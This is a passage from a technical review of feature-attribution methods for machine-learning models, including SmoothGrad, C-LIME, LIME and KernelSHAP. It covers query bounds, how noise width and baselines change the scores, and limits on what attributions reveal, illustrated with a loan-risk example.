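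On real data, the layer-1 ranking is often close to the exact one. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 for the neural networks that Kelodjou and colleagues tested on five data sets. A correlation of 0.79 means about one pair of features in ten is in the wrong order. The sizes of the scores were less reliable. For a random forest on credit-card data and a support vector machine on the bean data, the scores were on average about as accurate as giving every feature the same score.

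*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to place LIME's samples for tabular data where they best determine a linear formula. With one feature, these are two positions at equal distances on either side of the explained input. The method places most samples near these positions, adding a little random noise so that they don't all repeat the same query, and places one at the input itself.

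Stadler and colleagues compared this design with ordinary LIME at 11 points on a smooth curve with a single feature, using 10 samples per run and 100 runs at each point. The designed samples gave a lower average error at 10 of the 11 points, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 percent. This is weak evidence that the design would help with networks that have hundreds of inputs and many bends. They also chose the neighbourhood for each point by running LIME repeatedly, which uses many of the queries that the design is supposed to save.

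That procedure comes from *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020), which found that when LIME's closeness weights fall off more slowly, runs agree more but the linear formula fits the model less well. OptiLIME looks for the widest neighbourhood in which the formula still explains a chosen share of the weighted variation in the outputs, for example 90 percent. But changing the neighbourhood also changes the target value. The runs may agree more because they now describe a larger area, which doesn't help a user who wanted to know about the smaller one.

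### A repeatable result can be wrong

The easiest way to get the same ranking twice is to fix the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. This helps reproduce a published result, but it doesn't bring the scores closer to their target values. In the loan example, a SmoothGrad run occasionally hits the narrow spike and can return roughly +0.74 instead of −0.06. If the fixed seed produces such a run, the program will return +0.74 every time.

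A design without random draws can fail in the same way. If a program queries the lender's network at 31 points above and below the applicant's credit score, it gets predictions of 57.4 and 22.6 percent. The line through them has a slope of +0.56, although the average slope over the range is −0.09. Querying at 20 points above and below instead would give a slope of −0.075.

Running SmoothGrad with several seeds would probably show that the +0.74 was unusual. The two-point design has no randomness and returns +0.56 every time, so repeating it gives the user no disagreement between runs to treat as a warning sign.

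## How does the number of queries needed grow with the number of features?

A stopping rule determines during a run whether to draw more samples. A concentration bound limits the probability that the average of a random sample lands far from its target value, so it can be used to calculate how many samples are needed before the run starts.

### From an error tolerance to a sample size

The simplest such bound is Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent samples all lie within a range of width R, then

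P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²/R²).

A user who accepts a failure probability of δ can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for N:

N = R²/(2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

For an output between 0 and 1, keeping the error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes 185 samples, while keeping it below 0.01 takes 18,445. Reducing the failure probability takes far fewer extra samples. For an error below 0.1, going from a 5 percent to a 0.05 percent chance of failure raises the number of samples from 185 to only 415.

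The number of features, d, affects how many samples are needed when all the scores must be accurate at once. If each score has at most a δ/d chance of being inaccurate, the chance that any of them is inaccurate is at most δ, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2d/δ). With 64 features, this raises the number of samples needed from 185 to 393, provided every sample contributes to every score.

### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

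In SmoothGrad every sample does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the scores come within ε of their target values, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of noisy copies is at least a constant times

(G/ε)² · ln(d/δ),

where G is the greatest length of the gradient. The error here is the total (Euclidean) error, the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all scores. Going from 15 table columns to the 150,528 colour values of a small photograph multiplies the logarithm by only 2.6 at δ = 0.05, although G may grow as well.

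The largest slope, G, usually affects the number of queries more than the number of features, d, does. In the loan example, the slope on the narrow spike reaches about 40 percentage points per point of credit score in either direction. For an error below 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality then gives 118 million noisy copies. But with noise of 10 points, only about one copy in 1,500 lands on the spike, so the standard deviation of the slopes is about 1, and roughly 41,000 copies give the same precision. The 118 million copies would also be enough for a function whose slope is close to +40 or −40 everywhere. A user who can only query the model doesn't know its largest slope, which Hoeffding's inequality requires.

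C-LIME has to work out d slopes from single outputs, and its bound has an extra factor of d. For outputs between −1 and 1, the number of copies must be at least a constant times

d·ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖x‖ is the distance of the input from zero. If εσ² is the smallest of the four terms, halving the noise multiplies the bound by 16. If 1/σ² is the smallest, doubling the noise does the same. Small noise is a problem because a slope is a difference in outputs divided by a small distance, and the theorem allows outputs to differ greatly however close the copies are. The dependence on ‖x‖ probably comes from the proof, since moving the zero point of a scale doesn't change the slopes of a linear fit with an intercept.

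Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods on data with 2, 11 and 15 features, and the two sets of scores agreed with as few as 100 noisy copies. For a typical company in the 15-feature bankruptcy data, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, the C-LIME bound is about 128,000 multiplied by a constant whose value they do not state. The methods converged faster with less noise, although the bound predicts the opposite. They attribute this mismatch to worst-case steps in their proof. Their networks had only ten smooth units per hidden layer, and such small networks are often nearly linear close to an input, so 100 copies may be far too few for a large image network.

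### Shapley values: from 2ᵈ masks to about d log d

As Sarpong and Commey note, exact Shapley values for d features require the outputs for all 2ᵈ masks. At a thousand queries per second, that takes 17 minutes for 20 features and 12 days for 30.

Permutation sampling avoids this growth because it estimates averages. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the change when a feature becomes visible lies between −1 and 1, so its range R is 2. For 64 features, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,570 random orders are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its target with 95 percent probability. Each order takes 63 new queries because all orders share the baseline and the complete input, so the total is about 99,000 queries. With d features, the total grows as d·log d.

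Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, bound the total error instead, which is stricter. If 64 scores have equal errors, a total error of 0.1 leaves only 0.0125 for each. Their result covers unbiased KernelSHAP, a variant that averages weighted outputs instead of solving a regression. For outputs between −C and C, they give a sufficient number of

8C² · d·ln d / ε² · ln(2/δ)

queries. With d = 64, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 785,000. However, the proof replaces the sum 1 + ½ + … + 1/(d − 1) by log d, which is slightly too small if the logarithm is natural: the sum is 4.73 for 64 features, while ln 64 is 4.16. Using the sum itself gives about 879,000. The growth rate stays the same.

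If the model outputs a probability, we can subtract ½ from every output without changing the Shapley values. C is then ½, and the number of queries needed falls to about 220,000. The factor of d remains even though each mask contributes to all d scores, because the total error sums the sampling noise in those scores.

### Which masks to draw

While KernelSHAP favours nearly empty and nearly complete masks, leverage-score sampling, which Musco and Witter proposed in 2025, makes every mask size equally likely. The name comes from regression, where an observation's leverage measures how strongly it can affect the fit. Chen and colleagues then combined the two rules by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. With 64 features, the probabilities of two mask sizes are:

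| Sampling rule | Exactly 1 feature visible | Exactly 32 features visible |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Leverage-score sampling | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Li and colleagues prove that the geometric mean gives the lowest bound within their framework and removes the factor log d, so d/ε² · ln(1/δ) queries are enough, up to a constant. For 64 features, the bound falls only from 879,000 queries to about 728,000. For 3,072 features, it falls by a factor of 1.8.

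The bound for leverage-score sampling is nine times the one for KernelSHAP because it covers a version that first subtracts from each output a straight-line trend in the number of visible features. In the worst case, this subtraction triples the size of the outputs, and the bound grows with their square. For many models the subtraction makes the outputs smaller, so the larger bound doesn't mean the method is worse.

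Paired sampling follows each mask with its complement. Any output function is the sum of one part that is the same for both masks and another that changes sign between them. Only the second part affects the Shapley values, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits that part alone. For the product z₂·z₃, it is

½·[z₂·z₃ − (1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] = ½·(z₂ + z₃ − 1),

a linear formula with the correct score of ½ for each feature. This is why Mayer and Wüthrich could prove that paired sampling is exact when features interact at most in pairs. For 64 segments, 128 queries are then enough, either as one order and its reverse or as 63 suitable pairs of masks plus the baseline and the complete input.

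Without such a restriction, pairing can reduce or increase the error. Li and colleagues show that it lowers the expected squared error of unbiased KernelSHAP, for the same number of queries, whenever the outputs never change sign. Much of this gain comes from cancelling the average output, and subtracting that average directly has the same effect. After that subtraction, pairing doubles the expected squared error for an additive model, because the first output determines the complement's output, so the second query adds no information.

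Adalina, their own method, subtracts a running average of the outputs. If the outputs average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean square is 0.65 and their variance is 0.01, so the main term of the expected squared error falls by a factor of 65. Adalina's bound also grows only as d/ε², but its constants are so large that it gives 7.8 million queries for our 64 features and stays above the KernelSHAP bound until there are more than 10²² features. A slower-growing bound therefore doesn't show which method needs fewer queries in practice. In experiments on decision-tree models with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina did well on several related scores, but unbiased KernelSHAP could be significantly better for the Shapley value itself.

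Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, extend this idea by subtracting a formula whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, instead of a constant. Samples are used to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, and the formula's values are then added back. They show that the regression in KernelSHAP does this implicitly with a linear formula. For large N, the expected squared error is approximately V/N, where V depends on how masks are drawn and how well the formula fits. Their method, EASE, uses some pilot queries to choose the formula and how to draw masks. They report that EASE has lower errors than existing methods with the same number of queries.

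Liu and colleagues derive sample sizes at which V/N is an accurate formula for the error. The error can still be large at that point, so these sample sizes are not directly comparable to the other bounds.

| Method | Growth with d features | What the result controls |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | ln d | Total error, with probability 1 − δ |
| C-LIME | d·ln d | Total error, with probability 1 − δ |
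| KernelSHAP (unbiased) and leverage-score sampling | d·ln d | Total error, with probability 1 − δ |
| Geometric-mean sampling and Adalina | d | Total error, with probability 1 − δ |
| KernelSHAP (regression) | d·ln⁴ d | Accuracy of V/N as a formula for the expected squared error |
| Leverage-score sampling (regression) | d·ln² d | Accuracy of V/N as a formula for the expected squared error |

### Why 220,000 queries may be more than anyone needs

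Common budgets, such as LIME's default of 1,000 masks or RISE's 4,000 to 8,000, are far below these bounds. The KernelSHAP bound doesn't apply directly to LIME or RISE because they estimate different quantities, but we can still consider what it implies for budgets of this size.

When a model outputs a probability and has 64 input features, 1,000 queries keep the typical (root-mean-square) error of unbiased KernelSHAP below about 0.05 per score. The 64 scores add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.016. An error of 0.05 could therefore put most of the ranking in the wrong order, although this is only an upper bound on the typical error, which may be smaller.

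A sufficient number of queries has to work for every model whose outputs stay in the given range. Li and colleagues point out that the worst cases are often functions that take only the two extremes of that range. For an additive model, by contrast, Mayer and Wüthrich show that KernelSHAP's regression is exact as soon as the masks determine a unique fit. With 64 features, that takes 65 queries, consisting of 63 suitable masks, the baseline and the complete input.

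Real networks fall somewhere in between, and the sampled outputs give some indication of where. Mayer and Wüthrich derive a large-sample formula for the standard deviation of each KernelSHAP score, which a program can estimate from its own run. In a test with four features, the formula was already accurate at 256 samples. But four features have only 16 masks, so each mask appeared many times, which would not happen with 64 features. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses its own variance estimate to decide when to stop sampling.

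The guarantee can also be too weak to rank features reliably. A total error of at most ε guarantees the correct order of two features only if their target values differ by more than √2·ε, or 0.14 in our example. Guaranteeing the order of features whose values differ by 0.01 raises the bound from 220,000 to about 44 million queries.

### When each query is expensive

If a language model takes one second to process a prompt of 64 sentences, 1,000 queries take 17 minutes and 220,000 take two and a half days. The bound may also be much higher than for a classifier, because C has no natural limit if the output is the log-probability of a long answer.

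*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the expensive model only once, to get an answer. A smaller, open model then calculates how probable that answer is when parts of the prompt are hidden, and a weighted linear fit gives the scores. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and Qwen-8B calculated their probabilities. The scores therefore describe how Qwen-8B responds when sentences are hidden, and more queries to Qwen-8B wouldn't show whether GPT-4o-mini depended on the same sentences.

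They set the number of altered prompts to c·log K and describe its growth as logarithmic, but c and K also depend on the number of features, d. In the best setting for prompts with 12 or more sentences, K was 4√d and c was the smaller of d and 4K. For 13 sentences, that gives about 35 queries with natural logarithms, whereas hiding each sentence in turn takes 14. The number of queries grows roughly as d·log d up to 256 sentences, and more slowly after that because c is limited to 4K.

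Picov and Goru chose these settings by trial and gave no error bound. They compared the highest-scoring sentences with those human annotators had marked as supporting the answer, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For prompts with 9 to 11 sentences, RoPE-LIME scored 0.46 and hiding one sentence at a time scored 0.27. The comparison favours RoPE-LIME, because they picked the best of 18 settings on the same examples. Only 24 prompts had 12 or more sentences, and on these the best setting scored 0.69 and the next best 0.48. Agreement with annotators also doesn't measure estimation error, since a model may use sentences that a person would not.

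*ShaplEIG* (2026) reduces the number of queries by using earlier outputs to choose each mask. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for each untried mask and how uncertain that prediction is, and then queries the mask that should reveal the most about the Shapley values. In the paper's experiments, this method was more accurate than others when few queries were allowed. The reduction in queries depends on how well the Gaussian process predicts the outputs for untried masks.

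### When few features or interactions seem to matter

Strong assumptions can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose exactly one of 64 segments affects the output, which is 1 if that segment is visible and 0 otherwise. If a program shows half of the segments and hides the rest, it can tell from the output which half contains the right one. It then splits that half in the same way, and repeats until one segment is left. This takes six queries, and doubling the number of segments adds only one more.

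Now suppose the image has two identical watermarks, and the output is 1 if at least one is visible. The search finds one and gives the other a score of zero, although each has a Shapley value of ½. All six outputs are consistent with the assumption that only one segment matters, so the run gives no sign of the error.

The result can be worse if the output is 1 only when both watermarks are visible. Once a query separates them, every later output is 0, and the search usually ends at a segment that has no effect. Two more queries, one showing only the chosen segment and one hiding only that segment, would expose both mistakes.

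The assumption behind the 128-query result for paired sampling can fail too. Suppose the output is 1 only when three particular segments are all visible, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. In any order, the last of the three to appear gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the segment that originally appeared first. Averaging the two gives these segments ½ each and the middle one zero. The scores still add up to 1, so checking their sum doesn't reveal the error. A second run with a new random order reveals it two times out of three, by putting a different segment in the middle. Otherwise, both runs return the same wrong scores.

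## What does the attribution describe when queries are unlimited?

With unlimited queries, a sampled score reaches its target value. For most of these methods, that value is an average or is calculated from averages, and the sampling distribution determines how much each altered input counts. In the three-feature example f(z) = 2·z₁ + z₂·z₃, a program might keep each feature with probability p and fit a linear formula that weights all samples equally. With unlimited masks, the scores are 2, p and p, because showing feature 2 adds 1 only when feature 3 is visible, which has probability p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises feature 2's score from 0.5 to 0.9.

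### From noisy outputs to an average slope

SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same target value, even though SmoothGrad averages slopes and C-LIME fits a line to outputs. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any number of features, and the one-feature case is enough to explain why.

C-LIME samples noisy copies a = x + ε of the input x, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With unlimited copies, it finds the w and b that minimise E[(f(a) − b − w·ε)²] and uses w as the attribution score.

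1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so E[ε·(f(a) − b − w·ε)] = 0.
2. Since E[ε] = 0 and E[ε²] = σ², this simplifies to w·σ² = E[ε·f(a)]. The right-hand side is the covariance of a and f(a), a measure of how strongly input and output vary together. Hence w = cov(a, f(a)) / σ².
3. The normal density q(ε) has the slope q′(ε) = −(ε/σ²)·q(ε). We can therefore replace ε·q(ε) by −σ²·q′(ε), which gives cov(a, f(a)) = −σ² ∫ f(x + ε)·q′(ε) dε.
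4. Integration by parts moves the derivative from q to f. The boundary terms vanish because q falls off much faster than a network's output can grow. This leaves cov(a, f(a)) = σ²·E[f′(a)].

The last equation is Stein's lemma. Dividing it by σ² gives w = E[f′(a)], the average slope that SmoothGrad estimates. With several features, σ² becomes the covariance matrix Σ of the noise, and

scores = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)].

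For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the covariance between the perturbation ε and the output is E[ε⁴] = 3σ⁴. Dividing by the variance σ² gives C-LIME's score, 3σ². SmoothGrad averages the slopes 3ε² and also gets 3σ², although the slope at the input itself is 0.

Agarwal and colleagues state the result for any function, but step 4 fails if f has a jump. For example, a model that returns 1 above a threshold and 0 below it has zero slope everywhere except at the threshold, so SmoothGrad returns 0. For an input at the threshold, C-LIME returns about 0.4/σ. The output of a ReLU network has kinks but no jumps, so the two methods agree for these networks.

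### How the noise width changes the answer

In the loan example, the slope at the applicant's own credit score is zero. A second applicant has the same record, but her credit score is 30.5 points higher, which puts her on the rising side of the narrow spike. The table gives the average slope for each applicant, in percentage points of predicted risk per point of credit score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | First applicant | Second applicant |
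|---|---|---|
| 0 (slope at the input) | 0 | +39.9 |
| 1 point | 0.00 | +5.5 |
| 5 points | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 10 points | −0.06 | −0.09 |

With narrow noise, the second applicant's attribution indicates that a higher score would raise her risk, because it describes the spike. Wide noise gives the opposite result because the attribution then describes the trend around the spike. She has to choose the noise width based on the size of the score change she is considering.

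A "local" explanation can average over a region not much smaller than the data set, even when the noise width looks standard. This happened in Agarwal and colleagues' tests on bankruptcy data, which rescaled each of 15 features to a standard deviation of 1 across companies, then added noise with σ = 1. A noisy copy typically lies 3.9 units from the original company, while two companies picked at random typically lie 5.5 units apart.

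### The case for averaging

The slope at a single input can be a poor guide even to modest changes. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁) + 0.1·sin(30·x₂)

at (0, 0). The slopes are 1 and 3, so feature 2 ranks first, although changing it can never move the output by more than 0.1. With noise of σ = 0.1, the average slopes are about 1 and 0.03, and the ranking is more sensible for changes of that size.

Taking the slope of a wave sin(ωx) multiplies its amplitude by ω, and averaging that slope over Gaussian noise of width σ multiplies it by exp(−ω²σ²/2). The combined factor, ω·exp(−ω²σ²/2), is largest at ω = 1/σ, so each noise width favours waves of a particular length and weakens longer and shorter ones. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) compares this to a band-pass filter. It also proves that a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared slopes can give contradictory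 results when its settings change.

Averaging smooths out the erratic changes in slope that Smilkov and colleagues found between near-identical photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad for this reason when it traces predictions back to pixels in training images.

Averaging also makes the explanations of similar inputs more alike. If no gradient is longer than G, the target scores change at a rate of at most √(2/π)·G/σ, or about 0.8·G/σ, as the input moves. Agarwal and colleagues give this limit as G/(2σ), but their proof drops a constant factor. The function f(x) = |x|, where G is 1, exceeds their limit because its score changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near zero. Doubling the noise halves either limit.

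Steadiness is not evidence of accuracy, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly steady. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. They define and measure an "explanation gap", the distortion introduced when a method explains a smoother substitute for the network. If a single pixel changes the diagnosis, a smooth map that leaves it out is easier to read but doesn't show what caused the change.

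### A fit to one neighbourhood can fail in another

Han and colleagues describe eight attribution methods as versions of one procedure:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here G is a set of simple formulas, usually linear, Z is the distribution of the random changes ξ, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g at the changed input. C-LIME uses Gaussian noise and compares outputs, while SmoothGrad uses the same noise and compares slopes. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion use masks. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

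Two of these methods can give different attributions even for a linear model. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), noise-based methods return the slopes, 2 and 1. Mask-based methods with a baseline of zero return 2 and 10, because setting feature 2 to zero lowers the output by 10. Han and colleagues recommend noise for continuous features because it recovers the model's formula. The slopes suit an applicant who plans a small change, but someone asking why this output differs from the baseline's needs 2 and 10.

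Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if an explanation g* is fitted to one neighbourhood of x, its worst error in some other neighbourhood of x is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any formula in G can achieve over the whole input space. The proof finds the input where g* is most wrong and uses the straight line from x to that input as the second neighbourhood. The worst error on this line is therefore the worst error g* makes anywhere, which is at least d(f, G) by definition.

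If f(x) = |x| on the range from −1 to 1 and we explain it at x = 0.5, the formula g(x) = x is exact between 0 and 1 but off by 2 at −1. The best linear formula for the whole range is the constant ½, which is never off by more than ½, so d(f, G) is ½.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the second neighbourhood and requires only one bad input in it, so it doesn't show that an explanation fails just outside the area where it was fitted, or that its average error is large. If the model is in G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any failure.

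In a more practical version of the problem, Han and colleagues found that each attribution method was better at predicting the effect of the kind of change it had been built on. They used each method to explain a small network's life expectancy predictions for 100 test cases, then altered the features it had ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. The mask-based methods and integrated gradients did best when the features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added.

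### What LIME computes on images

For a linear image model, Garreau and Mardaoui derive LIME's target value exactly. The score of a segment is

Σ λᵤ · (ξᵤ − baselineᵤ),

where the sum covers the segment's pixels, λᵤ is the model's coefficient for pixel u and ξᵤ is the pixel's value. LIME's closeness weights make no difference in this case.

The default baseline replaces each masked segment with that segment's own average colour. If a model's output depended only on each segment's average brightness, every mask would produce the same output and every segment would score zero. A black baseline would avoid this except in segments that are already black.

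For nonlinear models, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients summed over each segment. On 1,000 small photographs, they measured the Jaccard overlap between the two methods' top five segments. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, three widely used networks gave overlaps of 0.43, 0.42 and 0.35. An overlap of 0.35 typically means that the two lists share two or three segments, while chance would give an overlap of about 0.05. Even where the lists agreed, the sizes of the scores differed considerably.

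Both methods compare the image with the same baseline, but LIME switches segments on and off independently, while integrated gradients fades them all in together. If the output is the product of three segments' visibilities, equal-weight LIME gives each segment a score of ¼ and integrated gradients gives each ⅓. Such interactions could explain part of the lower overlap in complex networks.

### Distance from the decision boundary

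LIME and SHAP attributions can fail to reflect how close an input is to a change in the model's behaviour. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* with a model that returns 2·x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. They set x₂ to 2 and vary x₁. The output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ rises above zero, so we might expect x₁ to matter more near zero.

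SHAP fills hidden features with values from the whole population. If both features follow independent standard normal distributions, the average outputs for a positive x₁ are:

- 0.5 with both features hidden
- 2 with only feature 1 visible
- 2 with only feature 2 visible
- 8 with both visible

Feature 1 adds 1.5 when it appears first and 6 when it appears second, so its Shapley value is 3.75. The calculation uses only the sign of x₁, so the result is the same at x₁ = 0.1 and x₁ = 3. LIME's scores for feature 1 are also constant on each side of the boundary. LIME's closeness weights depend on how many features are hidden, not on how far the replacement values are from the originals.

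Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to replacement values from similar records. Each record counts in proportion to exp(−D²/s²), where D is its distance from the explained input in the hidden features and s sets the width of the neighbourhood. For the same model, the formula gives these scores for feature 1:

| x₁ | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.31 |
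| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 3.75 | 0.04 |

On real data, the choice of neighbourhood can change the sign of a score. For a hot day in a bicycle-rental data set, SHAP gave temperature a positive score, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a negative one. Warm days have more rentals than the average day (the correlation over all days was +0.47), but among days about as hot as this one, extra heat went with slightly fewer rentals (−0.08). The second correlation is so small that the data are only weak evidence for the reversal.

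Trying another width takes no new queries, because the program only reweights outputs it already has. But a very small width leaves few records with any weight, which increases the estimation error. It also pushes all scores towards zero, since the replacement values become nearly identical to the originals. With many features, it is harder to tell which records are similar. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths.

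Fitting a line to nearby points does not solve the problem either, because the fitted slope can have the wrong sign. At (−0.2, 2), the slope for x₂ is −4, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the output, but across the boundary the slope is +8. With noise of σ = 1, about 42 percent of the copies cross the boundary, and C-LIME's target value is +1.05.

### Samples unlike any real input

Filling in hidden features with values from other people's records can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with data that lie on a ring. Combining the horizontal position of one point on the ring with the vertical position of another usually gives a point off the ring. Blanked-out image segments and Gaussian noise cause the same problem. A model can behave differently on artificial samples than on real ones, so an average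 over artificial samples may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the inputs it will receive in use.

Neighbourhood SHAP reduces the problem, because values from similar records are more likely to fit together. Another remedy is to draw the hidden features from their conditional distribution, using only values that plausibly occur alongside the visible ones, but this changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Ordinary SHAP gives all the credit to x₁. With conditional values, either feature alone reveals the output, so each gets half the credit, including x₂, which the model never uses. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two versions agree only if the features are independent. The conditional scores would mislead a developer who wants to know which columns the model uses, even though every sample behind them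 was realistic.

### What an author should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they do not present as an agreed standard. An author should state the fixed value used as the baseline, or describe the set of records it comes from and how many of them the program used. The author should also describe the neighbourhood by stating how hidden features get their values, or the distribution of the perturbations. Other items cover the output being explained, the grouping of features, the number of samples, the random seeds and the method's known weaknesses in that setting. Their example report, for a credit-risk model, specifies 1,000 reference records from the training data and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

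For the loan example, the entry could be: "Average change in predicted default risk per point of credit score; Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 points; all other columns fixed; 41,000 noisy copies." If the author had rescaled the columns first, a reader who didn't know the original units couldn't interpret "σ = 1".

These details also help when two attributions disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and rules for hidden features, and finally estimating the sampling error of each. They count the disagreement as substantive only if all of these match.

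## Does an attribution show what happens when a feature is changed?

The loan applicant wants to know whether her predicted risk will fall if she raises her credit score by 20 points. The developer of the X-ray model wants to know whether the output responds when the watermark changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at the answers to such questions if all we know about the model is that it belongs to a flexible class, such as neural networks. The proof assumes exact scores, so sampling error is not the cause.

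### Completeness, linearity and a yes-or-no question

The theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output for x minus the average output over the baseline distribution:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Linearity concerns additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), in which each feature has its own function and none of them interact. The score of feature j must then be the same as if f_j were the whole model. A model with one feature has only one score, which completeness determines, so the two properties together fix the scores of every additive model:

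φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)].

Exact SHAP values and integrated gradients both satisfy this formula. They can differ when features interact, but the proof needs only additive models.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the scores and answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Would 20 more points raise my risk?" She can use any rule, including one that takes her own record and the baseline into account. Sensitivity is the probability that she says yes when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that she says no when it is no. Each is the lowest value over all models in the class for which that answer is correct, rather than an average over patients as in medicine.

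The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is on this limit. No rule for reading the scores can achieve both a higher sensitivity and a higher specificity than that.

We need two assumptions. First, the class must be rich enough that we can change a model outside the neighbourhood without changing it inside. The class of large enough ReLU networks meets this condition. Second, the baseline distribution must put some weight outside the neighbourhood. Averaging over the training data normally ensures this, because the data include people whose credit scores are far from the applicant's.

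### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the proof with curves of a single feature, and the loan example can supply numbers for such curves. Suppose credit score is the only feature, the applicant has 640 points, and the baseline is a score of 700. Completeness then makes her attribution the predicted risk at 640 minus the predicted risk at 700. Here are three possible networks:

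| Network | Risk at 640 | Risk at 660 | Risk at 700 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 18% | 14% | +6 |
| B | 20% | 22% | 14% | +6 |
| C | 20% | 18% | 26% | −6 |

Gaining 20 points lowers the risk under A and raises it under B, but the attribution is +6 in both networks. Suppose the applicant uses a rule that leads her to answer "yes, the risk would rise" with probability h when she sees +6. Her sensitivity is at most h, because the correct answer under B is yes, and her specificity is at most 1 − h, because the correct answer under A is no. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which is the bound in the theorem.

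Network C behaves exactly like A up to 660 points and has the opposite attribution. We can get any other attribution by moving the curve up or down around 700. With many features, the same construction works on each f_j separately, so we can match a whole list of scores without changing the local behaviour.

With a baseline distribution, the size of the alteration depends on how much of the baseline's weight lies outside the neighbourhood. If that weight is q, raising the function there by r lowers the score by about q·r. If the model returns probabilities and only 5 percent of the baseline records lie outside, such changes can shift a score by at most 5 percentage points. The theorem is therefore most relevant when the question concerns a much smaller region than the baseline covers.

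A suitable baseline can therefore remove the problem. If the baseline is the applicant's own record with 660 points instead of 640, SHAP attributes +2 to credit score under A and −2 under B, and reversing the sign gives the effect of gaining the 20 points. Two queries to the model give the same number without an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly once the question is precisely defined.

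### Methods outside the theorem

LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the correct direction of the effect if the change is small enough.

If the slope at x is s and changes at a rate of at most L, its sign correctly predicts the direction of the output's change for any input change smaller than 2|s|/L. With a slope of −0.1 percentage points per point of credit score and L = 0.01, that covers changes of less than 20 points. SHAP with a fixed baseline has no such safe distance, because networks A and B could differ only at credit scores within one point of 640. However, a user who can only query the model doesn't know L, and a slope of zero gives no direction.

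The same construction can also apply to methods the theorem doesn't cover. For an additive model and a single baseline, occlusion returns the same scores as SHAP. So does LIME with masks, if its penalty and feature selection are switched off, because the masked outputs follow a linear formula that the fit then recovers. Either method would give +6 for both Network A and Network B.

Using a less flexible class of models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for polynomials, the sign can still be wrong at least a quarter of the time. For example, if f(x) = x² and the inputs and the baseline are both spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is ⅓. The attribution is therefore x² − ⅓, while the slope is 2x, and their signs differ for half of the inputs.

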